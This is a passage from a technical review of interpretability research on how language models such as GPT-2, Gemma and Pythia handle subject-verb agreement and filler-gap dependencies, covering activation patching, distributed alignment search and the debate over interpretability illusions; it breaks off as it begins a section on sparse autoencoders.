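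When the subject and verb were adjacent, the total effect in GPT-2 was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model. An effect of 1,000 means the right verb was about 32 times as probable as the wrong one, a logit difference of about 3.5, which is close to GPT-2 small's score on the indirect-object task. The preference in a typical sentence is probably weaker, because a few sentences with very large ratios can dominate the average. Larger models did not have larger effects. Putting a phrase with another noun between the subject and verb lowered the effect, as expected, but putting adverbs there raised it. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb signals an upcoming verb. They found that adding adverbs made both verb forms more probable, and the right one more so.

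To find where the effect passes through the network, they patched one neuron at a time and measured the relative change in y. They count 768 "neurons" per layer in GPT-2 small, which is the width of the residual stream, so these are coordinates of a vector of that width, not the 3,072 hidden units of the MLP. For each layer, they averaged the largest 5% of the neuron effects.

In GPT-2, the effect kept growing towards the top of the network when the verb directly followed its subject. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effect peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, one of which is active only when subject and verb are adjacent. They compare this to 2019 work by Lakretz and colleagues, who identified individual number units in LSTMs, an older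 kind of network, and also found different mechanisms for short and long distances. Transformer-XL showed the same split as GPT-2. XLNet showed the second pattern for every kind of sentence, which Finlayson and colleagues took as evidence of a single mechanism.

A single mechanism may produce both curves. The paper doesn't specify at which token the experimenters overwrote the neurons. If it was the subject, then in "The athlete" that token is also the last one, so a neuron there can affect the verb directly, right up to the final layer. In "The athlete gently", the model predicts the verb at "gently", and a neuron at "athlete" can affect that prediction only if a later attention head carries its output across. After the last attention layer, no head can do this, so the effect must be zero. This would also explain the XLNet result, because XLNet predicts each word from a separate placeholder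 position, never from the subject.

If this reading is right, the experiment is weak evidence for two mechanisms, but it still shows roughly when the transport step happens. By the layers where the curve falls, the rest of the network has mostly stopped using the number information at the subject's position. The curves had similar shapes in all sizes of GPT-2, but the peaks were lower and broader in the larger models, so these models seem to spread the computation over more neurons.

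Finlayson and colleagues also checked whether different sentences depend on the same neurons. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium, kinds of sentence that were more similar grammatically tended to share more of their top 5% of neurons. They chose that layer because its overlaps best matched their similarity scores, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. More recently, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) examined the same question for kinds of agreement other than subject-verb agreement.

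In GPT-2 small, the same intervention on attention heads, replacing a head's value with its value from the other sentence, had no consistent effect across sentence types, and the positive and negative effects roughly cancelled out. Setting heads to zero gave more consistent results and always implicated head 0.10, which attends to the second word of the prompt. That word is usually the subject in these templates, so it is unclear whether the head responds to the word or to its position.

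### One head and one direction in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, had more success with heads in the 18-layer Gemma 2B. Their English sentences come from CausalGym and have a relative clause after the subject, as in "The executive that embarrassed the manager has". They patched activations from these sentences into versions with the opposite grammatical number and tracked the logit difference between "has" and "have".

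The effect of patching the residual stream shifts from "executive" to the last token at the attention part of layer 13. L13H7 had by far the clearest role of any individual head. (The main agreement head in Pythia-1b is also L13H7, by coincidence.) L17H4, in the last layer, had the next clearest role, while L17H7 worked against the correct verb.

L17H4 attends mainly to the subject noun, while L13H7 spreads its attention broadly over the sentence. Patching also showed that "that" and "embarrassed" pick up information about the subject's number in the middle layers, so L13H7 may collect it from several positions rather than directly from "executive".

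The head has only a small part of the direct effect on the logits. Most of that comes from the MLPs of layers 13 to 16, and the largest contribution, from the MLP in layer 13, is mainly due to neuron 2069. Gemma's MLPs are gated, so if x is the normalised residual stream, a neuron's value is

n = g(x · w_gate) · (x · w_in)

The function g is close to zero for negative inputs and positive for larger ones. It determines whether the neuron is active, and x · w_in determines the sign of its activation. When neuron 2069 has a positive activation, it raises the logits of "are", "were" and "aren" (the first piece of "aren't") and lowers those of singular verbs. When the activation is negative, it raises the logits of "is", "has" and "was" and lowers those of the plural forms. In an ordinary MLP like GPT-2's, a neuron's activation can't be large and negative, so promoting singular verbs in some contexts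 and plural verbs in others would take at least two neurons.

To connect the head to the neuron, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the dot product of L13H7's output with w_in for neuron 2069. The result was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. They then applied principal component analysis to the head's outputs, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The position of an output along the first such direction, v, was enough to tell singular from plural. As a simplification, then, the head writes

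constant + s · v

where s is positive for a plural subject and negative for a singular one. Neuron 2069 picks up s and adds plural or singular verb forms accordingly. Other neurons in later layers use the same signal. In layer 17, for example, neuron 1138 has a gate that opens only for plural subjects, and it then raises plural verbs in several languages other than English, such as Italian "avevano" and Spanish "poseen".

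This account covers three steps (a head, a direction and a set of neurons), and the weights and activations are consistent with it at each step. It is not a complete circuit, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà report no faithfulness score for it. They also used a single sentence structure.

### The English direction in Spanish sentences

For the Spanish experiment, GPT-4 supplied nouns and verbs, and the researchers kept those that are a single token in Gemma's vocabulary. They built sentences in the style of the English ones and repeated the search. L13H7 again moved the subject's grammatical number to the last position, L17H4 helped, and L17H7 worked against the correct verb. The main difference was that the MLP in layer 17, which contains neurons specialised in languages other than English, contributed more.

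Finding the same head in both languages doesn't prove that it writes the same signal in both. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested this by taking v from the English sentences and adding it to the output of L13H7 at the last token of a Spanish one:

output of L13H7 ± α · v_English

They chose the strength α on a separate set of sentences. Adding the English direction after singular Spanish subjects reversed the sign of the average logit difference, so the model favoured the plural verb. Subtracting it after plural subjects produced the opposite reversal. In the example they print, the ten most probable next tokens originally include the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue". After steering, those three are gone and the plurals "son" and "eran" appear, but most of the other tokens, such as "de", "en" and "y", remain.

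The experiment shows that later layers respond to the English direction in Spanish text as they would to Spanish number. Because the researchers tuned α, the experiment doesn't show that the head's normal signal is strong enough to decide the verb. The patching results are better evidence for that.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found equivalent heads in two related models, L22H6 in Gemma 7B and L19H3 in Gemma 2 2B. Steering was less effective in Gemma 2 2B, where it reduced the Spanish logit difference considerably in both directions but reversed it only for plural subjects. They warn against extending the result to more distant languages, since English and Spanish are fairly closely related and have similar agreement rules.

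*Learning to Agree* (Hanna, 2023) provides some independent support from another model family. It ran an automatic circuit search on Pythia-160m, which patches one connection between components at a time and deletes those that barely affect the prediction. For sentences like "The customers the chef likes come", it found that head 6.4 passes information about grammatical number to the MLPs of layers 8 to 10 and also affects the logits directly. Converting the head's output into logits showed that it raises the plural verbs "are", "were", French "sont" and Dutch "hebben".

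This closely resembles the Gemma circuit, with one main head followed by several MLPs and a signal that applies across languages. But Hanna presented it on a poster marked as work in progress, with one example sentence and no faithfulness score. It makes the Gemma result more believable but is not strong evidence on its own.

### Removing agreement from GPT-2

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) try to remove the subject's number from the model. Their method, circuit probing, works on the attention part or the MLP of one layer at a time. It freezes the weights and learns which neurons to keep so that the output vectors fall into two clusters, one for singular subjects and one for plural ones. A neuron here means a column of any weight matrix in that part of the layer. A penalty keeps the selection small. The researchers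 then delete the selected neurons from the full model and check whether it still chooses correctly between "is" and "are". As a control, they delete the same number of neurons at random from those not selected.

The search used sentences with one distracting noun, as in "the farmers that the taxi driver admires", and looked for the subject's number at the last token. In GPT-2 small, deleting the neurons it found in the attention part of layer 6 made agreement substantially worse, even in sentences with two distracting nouns, which the search had not used. Random deletions did no harm. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the intact model's top 15 predictions include "were", "are" and "have". Without the layer-6 neurons, "were" drops to the bottom of the list and "is" enters it, but the predictions are still sensible continuations.

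In GPT-2 medium, the same procedure found no deletion that lowered agreement by much, though deletions in the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18 caused small drops. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several circuits in different layers compute the subject's number redundantly. They also say that circuit probing can't show that a computation is absent.

Circuit probing does work in GPT-2 medium on a related task, choosing reflexive pronouns, which also depend on number ("the consultants injured themselves"). Deleting the neurons it found in layer 7's attention clearly harmed the model's choice of pronoun, so the method isn't simply too weak for a model of this size. The two small drops for agreement would also be expected if the computation were split, and they fit the finding by Finlayson and colleagues that larger models spread agreement over more neurons.

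Alternatively, the search might have found neurons in GPT-2 medium that carry grammatical number but missed the ones the model uses for agreement. It favours neurons whose output separates singular from plural, whether or not later layers use that output. In GPT-2 small, it found such neurons in most attention layers, but deleting them did so much damage only in layer 6. Deleting the neurons selected in layers 7 and 18 of GPT-2 medium together would be a natural test, but Lepori and colleagues report deletions from one place at a time. Redundancy seems the better explanation, although nobody has shown it directly.

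In a second experiment, Lepori and colleagues searched for neurons that compute the number of the distracting noun, "parents" in "the farmer near the parents", at that noun's own position. The best candidates were in very early MLPs, in layer 0 of GPT-2 small and layer 1 of GPT-2 medium. Deleting them reduced agreement with "farmer" almost to chance in both models, while random deletions had little effect. These neurons apparently register number for nouns in general, and without them the model has no number for the subject. GPT-2 medium therefore has a single set of neurons that agreement depends on. If it has redundant circuits, they come into play later, when the model moves the subject's number to the verb.

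The results for GPT-2 medium and Gemma 2B are compatible because the studies used different methods. Ferrando and Costa-jussà restored activations, which can reveal a redundant component, while Lepori and colleagues deleted neurons, which can miss it. Gemma 2B's L17H4, which attends directly to the subject, is also a candidate for a second route.

### A verb-conjugation circuit with weak scores

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, tried to build a circuit for GPT-2 small in the style of the indirect-object work. In the very short prompts, "Alice" should be followed by "walks" and "Alice and Bob" by "walk". Other versions add negation, pronouns, an opening adverb, the past tense or irregular verbs. Africa ranked the heads by the effect of patching them, then added them one by one to a circuit as long as they improved its accuracy. He replaced the activations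 of heads outside the circuit with those from other, randomly chosen prompts.

For the basic prompts, a circuit of 12 heads reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the full model. These scores are close, but guessing between two verb forms would score 0.50, so the model itself is barely doing the task. Every subject in this condition is also singular, so a circuit that favoured "walks" regardless of the subject would get everything right. The paired scoring of Yao and colleagues avoids this problem. With plural subjects, the circuit grew to 23 heads and scored 0.53, while the model scored 0.88. For the condition that combines all the complications, the circuit needed 125 of the model's 144 heads to reach 0.80, while the full model scored perfectly.

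Africa acknowledges the likely causes. The greedy search can miss heads that matter only in combination, and it never considered the MLPs, which do much of the computation for agreement in Gemma and Pythia. Many of the chosen heads attend mostly to the first token. In these prompts that token is usually "Alice", so the attention patterns can't show whether a head attends to it as the subject or as the start of the text. The study is useful mainly as a warning that a small circuit may not explain agreement at all, even if its score is close to the model's.

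It also points to different layers from the ones Lepori and colleagues found. The head with the largest effect is 11.7, and the second and fourth largest are also in layer 11, far from layer 6. The prompts may explain part of the difference. After "Alice", the model predicts the verb at the subject itself, so no transport is needed, whereas sentences with a distracting noun require the transport step that layer 6 seems to perform.

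### How the model picks the subject

Studies of whole attention heads and neurons can identify which head carries number and whether a neuron pushes the verb toward singular or plural. This is more specific than studying the residual stream alone. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, point out that different sets of heads can produce similar residual representations, and that research on shared syntactic mechanisms has largely not examined heads.

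The experiments explain much less about how the model determines grammatical number. The early MLPs in GPT-2 register whether a noun is singular or plural, but deleting them doesn't reveal how. For "keys", the number might come almost directly from the token. "Alice and Bob" is harder because two singular names make a plural subject. The only study here that used such subjects failed to find a circuit for them.

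They also don't explain how the model chooses the right noun. In "The executive that embarrassed the manager", both nouns have a grammatical number. L13H7 spreads its attention over the whole sentence, but its output reflects the number of "executive". Whatever marks "executive" as the subject is the same in both sentences of a pair, so patching can't detect it.

"The friend near the lawyers" and "The friend that the lawyers" contain the same nouns in the same order, but the next verb agrees with "friend" in the first and "lawyers" in the second. Patching between them could help isolate how a model chooses the subject, because the number of each noun stays fixed. None of these studies ran that comparison.

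## Filler-gap dependencies located with learned subspaces

Patching a whole head or residual vector moves everything that differs between two sentences. Ferrando and Costa-jussà learned more about agreement in Gemma by isolating one direction in a head's output. Most work on filler-gap dependencies looks for such directions from the start, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

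### Swapping one direction between two sentences

An activation is a list of numbers, and the individual numbers need not mean anything. DAS describes the activation along a new set of axes, rotated from the original ones, in the hope that one of them carries the variable of interest. It swaps the coordinate on that axis between two inputs and rotates back. If a is a unit vector along the axis, the new activation is

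b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here b is the activation from the base sentence, which the model is processing, and s is the activation from the source sentence. The dot products are the coordinates of b and s along the axis a. The part of b orthogonal to a does not change.

Suppose the base sentence is "I know that the man liked" (next word "him"), the source is "I know who the man liked" (next token a full stop), and the swap happens at "the" after one of the middle layers. Although "the" appears in both sentences, attention heads have by then copied information from "that" or "who" into the residual stream at that position. The real vectors there have a couple of thousand numbers, but this example uses two, with b = (1, 2) for the base, s = (4, 3) for the source and a = (0.6, 0.8) for the direction being tested. The coordinates on a are 2.2 for the base and 4.8 for the source. The swap adds 2.6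 · a to b, which gives (2.56, 4.08), whose coordinate on a is 4.8, the same as the source's. If a carries the variable "a filler is waiting for its gap", the model should now predict a full stop after "I know that the man liked".

Nobody knows a in advance. DAS starts from a random direction, leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts a by gradient descent to minimise

−log p(the source's next word | the base sentence, after the swap)

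averaged over many sentence pairs. Researchers learn a separate direction for each layer and position, then test it on new pairs. The usual score is the log odds-ratio, which is how far the swap moves the logit difference from the base's word towards the source's. If the model preferred "him" by 2 before the swap and prefers the full stop by 3 after it, the score is 5. A swap can also score 5 without changing the prediction, if the model preferred "him" by more than that.

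Because DAS trains on the model's output, any direction that moves the output the right way satisfies its training objective. In one of their first experiments, Geiger and colleagues found a perfect alignment for lexical entailment, a relation between word meanings, but closer inspection showed that the representation could be decomposed into information about the identity of the words. The results for "who" and "what" below are open to a similar doubt.

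### DAS against other ways of finding a direction

CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues, compares DAS with six alternatives on 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All but one of the tasks come from SyntaxGym, an older collection of grammatical tests. For each task, layer and position, every method used 400 training examples to find a direction, and the experimenters then swapped activations along that direction in 100 new examples. They scored each method by taking its result at the best position in each layer and averaging over layers.

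DAS had by far the largest effect. They then repeated the experiment with arbitrary answers, for example replacing "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give" in a gender-agreement task. No model has a mechanism for this, so selectivity, the score on the real task minus the score on the arbitrary one, should show how much of the effect comes from the model rather than the method.

| Method | Effect, Pythia-1b | Selectivity, Pythia-1b | Effect, Pythia-6.9b | Selectivity, Pythia-6.9b |
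|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS is no more selective than an ordinary probe in the larger models. Judging by the figures for Pythia-1b, DAS also moved "dog" and "give" by at least 7.4 on average at the positions where it did best on the real task. So a high DAS score shows that the model's activations distinguish the two sentences at that point and that the later layers can turn this distinction into a different output, but not that they normally do. Arora and colleagues also found some effect in an untrained model with random weights. They had expected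 this from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which introduced a version of DAS that learns how many directions to swap.

### Stages in learning

Even so, the location of the effects is informative, because DAS and probing largely agree on which positions matter. Arora and colleagues followed two tasks through the training of Pythia-1b. The filler-gap task uses long sentences like "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", which should be followed by a full stop. If "that" replaces "who", the next word should be "him". At step 2,000 of 143,000, the effect appears at "who", at the following "the" and at the last word. Sometime after step 10,000, it also appears at the verb "forged".

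The other task concerns negative polarity items, words like "any" that normally need a negative or similar context. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but if "No" is replaced with "The", the sentence needs "some" instead. At step 1,000 the effect is at "No" and at the final verb. The auxiliary "has" becomes important by step 2,000 and "that" by step 3,000. In both tasks, the model seems to learn to pass information directly from the first word to the last, and later to pass it through words in between.

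Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns these mechanisms in discrete stages. Kumon and Yanaka patched whole activations at six checkpoints of the same model, without training a direction, and found that filler-gap effects grew steadily, fastest in the early layers. The two findings are compatible if new positions join the mechanism at particular times while the effect at each one grows gradually. But with so few checkpoints, a fast gradual change would look much like a jump. Frequency also affected the timing. Embedded questions ("I know who...") had nearly reached their final scores by step 4,000, while the much rarer pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was...") were still short of theirs at step 10,000.

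### One direction, seven constructions

Linguists have long held that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share a single kind of dependency. Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to test whether language models represent them that way. They learned a direction from some constructions, then swapped the activations' components along it in sentences of another. The table lists their seven constructions and how often each occurs in the 16,622 sentences of an English web corpus. The two kinds of embedded question have a single combined count.

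| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) | 308 |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked (.) | I wonder if the man liked (him) | 308 |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like (?) | Did the man like (him) | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) | 504 |
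| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) | 6 |

Each construction also has an inanimate version ("I know what the man built"), and both versions have a longer, two-clause form. The main results are for Pythia 1.4B, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models behaved similarly.

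One control was agreement, which spans a similar distance. The other contrasted verbs that take no object, like "ran", with verbs that do, like "liked". The next word in this second control is also either a full stop or "him", so a direction that only promoted full stops over pronouns would transfer to it. At every position in the one-clause sentences, transfer to other filler-gap constructions was significantly stronger than to either control.

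In the main experiment, the researchers trained on all constructions but one and tested on each in turn, taking the best layer at each position. They fitted a regression to the scores, and its coefficients imply these averages:

| Tested construction | Filler | "the" | "man" | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set, same animacy | 4.04 | 3.97 | 2.99 | 11.55 |
| In the training set, different animacy | 1.16 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 7.09 |
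| Held out, same animacy | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 10.83 |
| Held out, different animacy | 0.54 | 1.83 | 0.95 | 6.77 |

A direction learned on other constructions keeps about half its effect at the filler, about 60% at "the" and nearly all of it at the verb, which strongly supports a shared representation. But at the filler, switching from "who" to "what" within a construction reduces the effect more than switching to a new construction does, although standard accounts of English filler-gap dependencies give animacy no such role.

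Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in psycholinguistics, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if its words recur. Perhaps the model never stores the fact that a filler is pending without also marking what kind of filler it is. But some of the animacy effect may come from the choice of sentences. The inanimate sentences mostly replace "him" with "it" and "liked" with "built", so changing the animacy usually also changes both the verb and the pronoun that the swap has to suppress. The effect at "the" is harder to explain this way because the swap happens before the verb, but even there the training aimed to suppress a particular pronoun.

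### Why some constructions transfer better

Boguraev and colleagues then trained directions on one construction at a time and tested how well each worked on the others. They call a construction a source if its direction works well on other constructions, and a sink if other constructions' directions work well on it. Frequent constructions tended to be weak sinks and, less clearly, strong sources. They propose that frequent constructions appear often enough in training for a model to develop robust mechanisms for them, and that it handles rare ones by reusing mechanisms from other constructions. Pseudo-clefts fit this explanation well, since they are rare and receive a lot of transfer.

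Two constructions don't fit this pattern. Topicalization is just as rare but receives little transfer, and relative clauses are the most frequent construction but a poor source. The researchers attribute this to how similar the constructions are grammatically. Topicalization is the only construction with a full phrase as its filler, and relative clauses are the only ones inside a noun phrase. A second regression supports this explanation. At "the", where the average score is about 2, pairs of constructions with the same type of filler score 2.1 higher than pairs with different types. Being embedded under the same kind of phrase is associated with a similar increase.

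This is plausible, but the frequency trend rests on six different counts, two of them tied, and the researchers explained the exceptions after seeing them. Embedded questions also complicate the explanation. They showed less transfer than most when held out, supposedly because they are frequent enough not to need other mechanisms. Yet when "know" questions were held out, the training set still contained the almost identical "wonder" questions. The "wonder" questions may have been too diluted by the other five to help much.

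Boguraev and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", to test whether directions learned from one-clause sentences transfer across clauses. The directions worked up to "nurse", before there is any sign of a second clause. The effect dropped at "said" and recovered gradually up to "liked". They note that verbs like "said" never appeared in the one-clause training sentences. A simpler explanation may be that the direction for a verb was learned from verbs with a gap right after them, while at "said" the model has to retain the filler for later. A model could track fillers across clauses correctly and still fail this test if it represents "gap here" and "gap still to come" in different directions.

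### Models trained on a child's quantity of text

Pythia models are trained on far more text than any person encounters. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair repeated part of the experiment on a model with the GPT-2 small architecture trained on the BabyLM corpus, about 100 million words chosen to resemble what an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. They studied main-clause questions, which are common, and topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children.

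For questions, the best score rose from about 0.8 after 1 million tokens to 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million. The very low starting score suggests that DAS was not creating the effect by itself, since training should then have mattered less. By the end of training, directions also transferred between the constructions, though less well than within them. A direction learned on topicalization scored 7.8 on questions, and one learned on questions scored 6.2 on topicalization.

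Desai and Nair had instead expected the frequent construction to be the better source. The asymmetry disappeared at later checkpoints. This is another reason to doubt a simple link between frequency and transfer.

They also conclude that the model learns too slowly to represent how children learn, since children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at 18 months. They estimate that 10 million tokens correspond to the ages of two to five, and the effect is still weak after that much training. But they take their thresholds for "weak" and "strong" from CausalGym, which averages over layers, while they report the best layer. This makes the threshold for a strong effect too easy to reach, so the model may learn even more slowly than they say. The comparison with children is also imprecise, because a child's sensitivity and a log odds-ratio have no common scale.

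### Three heads in Pythia 1B

Boguraev and colleagues studied the residual stream. Kumon and Yanaka used ordinary activation patching in Pythia 1B to look for the components that write the filler information to it. Their sentences cover the same seven constructions but draw on a vocabulary of 4,275 words and vary the fillers and the next words. Their control was a factual task, completing "Paris is the capital of".

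The same few heads, most clearly 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, had large effects at the verb in all seven constructions. The filler-gap signal in the residual stream at the verb rises sharply around layer 7, as expected if these heads deliver it. MLPs process the filler at its own position in earlier layers and the signal at the verb in later layers. The same heads stood out in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions. Larger Pythia models and Gemma 3 also have a small group of heads that the constructions share. Negative polarity items showed no such pattern across eight constructions, so the method does not always find a shared mechanism.

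Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by a constant and measured the model's accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs in which one sentence is ungrammatical. Factors above 1 improved accuracy on the filler-gap tests or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. These tests included gaps in subject position, which the original search had not covered. With one exception, accuracy on tests with room for improvement rose steadily as the factor increased from 0.8 to 1.5.

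Agreement improved too, but only in sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads might track hierarchical structure more generally. If so, agreement is a poor control for filler-gap mechanisms, though the DAS directions transferred to it only weakly.

HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another when superficial clues mislead. In Gemma 3 1B IT, an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, scaling the model's own filler-gap heads by a factor of 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%. Guessing would get 50%, so the model still barely does the task.

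Their last experiment compared patching with DAS on sentences with entirely new words and a new template. The patching results hardly changed, while the DAS directions largely failed, although DAS came closer to the patching results on individual heads. Boguraev and colleagues' constructions share much of their vocabulary, so the directions behind the transfer results above may be more closely tied to particular words than the transfer scores suggest. Shared words can't explain all of the transfer, since the agreement control contains them too and showed little transfer.

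### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a swap may change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. New test sentences can expose overfitting, but this problem can persist on them.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x). The output is 2 times the second unit plus the third, so it equals x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

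The next swap is along the direction halfway between the first two units, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their difference along this direction comes entirely from the first unit, but the swap raises both units by 2. The result is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the third unit, which normally carries the input, still holds 1.

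Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to look for the position signal, which the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers to indicate which name came first. One place they searched was the layer 8 MLP, which lies between these two groups of heads but plays little part in the circuit. Its 3,072 hidden units write to a residual stream 768 wide, so at least three quarters of the directions in the MLP's hidden space are disconnected from its output.

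The table shows what percentage of the logit difference between the names was removed by each swap. When a swap removes more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the experimenters swapped | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
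| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the DAS direction removes nearly half of the model's preference. Most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that later layers can't read, and swapping the entire activation does nothing useful. The experimenters could even find a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, all three swaps give similar results. The direction there also closely matches the one that most affects the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. (The residual stream has no strictly disconnected directions, so for that column they removed the part that the name movers' queries can't read.)

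The filler-gap studies mostly intervene on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to this illusion. Everything the model computes at a position passes through the stream there, so no signal from an earlier component can bypass the swap. Their argument covers the last position, but at "who" or "the" in a filler-gap sentence, the information may already have moved to other words, so the swap may not capture all of it.

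When the illusion occurs, patching a direction typically has more effect than patching the whole activation. In the attention layers, Kumon and Yanaka mostly found that DAS directions had less effect than patching the full output, especially in the early and middle layers. In the later heads, DAS slightly overestimated the effect. So there is little sign that a dormant pathway explains the main filler-gap results, though nobody has applied Makelov and colleagues' full set of checks to them.

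### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, a network's activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

They illustrate this with the three-unit network. Its third unit is the correct answer by construction, but it isn't at right angles to every disconnected direction. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector produces only 20% of the original effect (an output of 1.8 instead of 5), so the test would reject the correct answer.

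The 20% result comes from using (0, 0.4, 0.2) in a swap formula that needs a unit vector, when this vector is shorter than that. Once rescaled, it gives an output of exactly 5, so the correct direction passes the test. The "illusory" direction also passes, because the network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The example therefore can't show whether the test is sound. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the faithful one. Their argument relies on GPT-2, where swapping the whole MLP activation has no useful effect.

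Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components normally share a signal, so a single component that removes almost half of the preference is important even if the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues seem to be right when the goal is to find where a model stores something, because a researcher who looked only at the logits would have mislocated the position signal.

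The filler-gap studies also report shifts in log odds rather than the share of changed predictions. If small shifts that leave the prediction unchanged don't count as evidence against DAS, they shouldn't count as evidence for a filler-gap mechanism either. This affects the early positions most, because a score of 2 at the filler may not change the predicted word, while a score of 11 at the verb almost certainly does in most sentences.

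### More powerful maps

DAS assumes that the variable lies along a straight direction. If a model stores it in a more complicated way, one could replace the rotation with a non-linear map, swap a coordinate of the result and map back. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, some such map will match any network to any algorithm, so a match by itself would not show that the model uses the variable.

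Roughly, if a layer's activations still differ for every input, a sufficiently powerful map can itself compute the answer and put it in the coordinate that the experimenter swaps. The network then only has to be able to produce each possible output. Sutter and colleagues achieved 100% accuracy on the indirect-object task with randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing about names or sentences. Simpler maps were enough as training went on, so the complexity of the map does provide some information about the model.

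According to Sutter and colleagues, the problem doesn't arise for linear maps, which include the rotations in all the filler-gap studies. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to those studies, but weaker versions of the same worry do, since Arora and colleagues found that even a single direction has some effect in an untrained model. Using only linear maps also makes the studies' conclusions depend on the assumption that filler information is linear. A failed transfer, such as the one at "said", could mean that the model has no shared variable there, or that it has one in a form DAS can't detect.

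### A shared variable with a known location

The evidence for a shared filler-gap variable is stronger than the evidence for a filler-gap circuit. DAS and head patching make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 contribute in every construction, but they may not carry the same signal each time. The transfer of a DAS direction suggests that the signal is similar, though perhaps only for familiar words. In Pythia, then, information about a pending filler travels from the filler through the words in between and reaches the verb in the middle layers, in a form that several constructions partly share.

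Calling these parts a circuit, in the sense of the indirect-object work, would also require showing that they are sufficient. Nobody has ablated everything outside the three heads and the MLPs around them to see whether the model still predicts a gap. Kumon and Yanaka never reduced the heads below 80% of their normal output, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour would survive without them. Patching identified the early MLPs, heads and late MLPs separately, so the connections between them are also untested. Path patching could show whether the heads use the early MLPs' output. Nobody has identified which neurons or features in the late MLPs lower the probability of an object, the way Ferrando and Costa-jussà did for verb forms in Gemma.

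## Agreement circuits built from sparse autoencoder features

DAS finds only variables that a researcher has thought of in advance. Studying whole heads and neurons requires no such guess, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, describe a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that responds to sentences about the meaning of songs, to objects in containers and to historical dates. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, say this probably happens because models have to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. If such a neuron turns up in an agreement circuit, it is hard to tell which of its functions matters there.

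Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these functions. Marks and colleagues used them to build circuits for agreement, and Hanna and Mueller applied much the same method to temporarily ambiguous sentences.

### Splitting an activation into features

An SAE rewrites an activation x as

x = Σ_i f_i(x) · v_i + b + ε(x)

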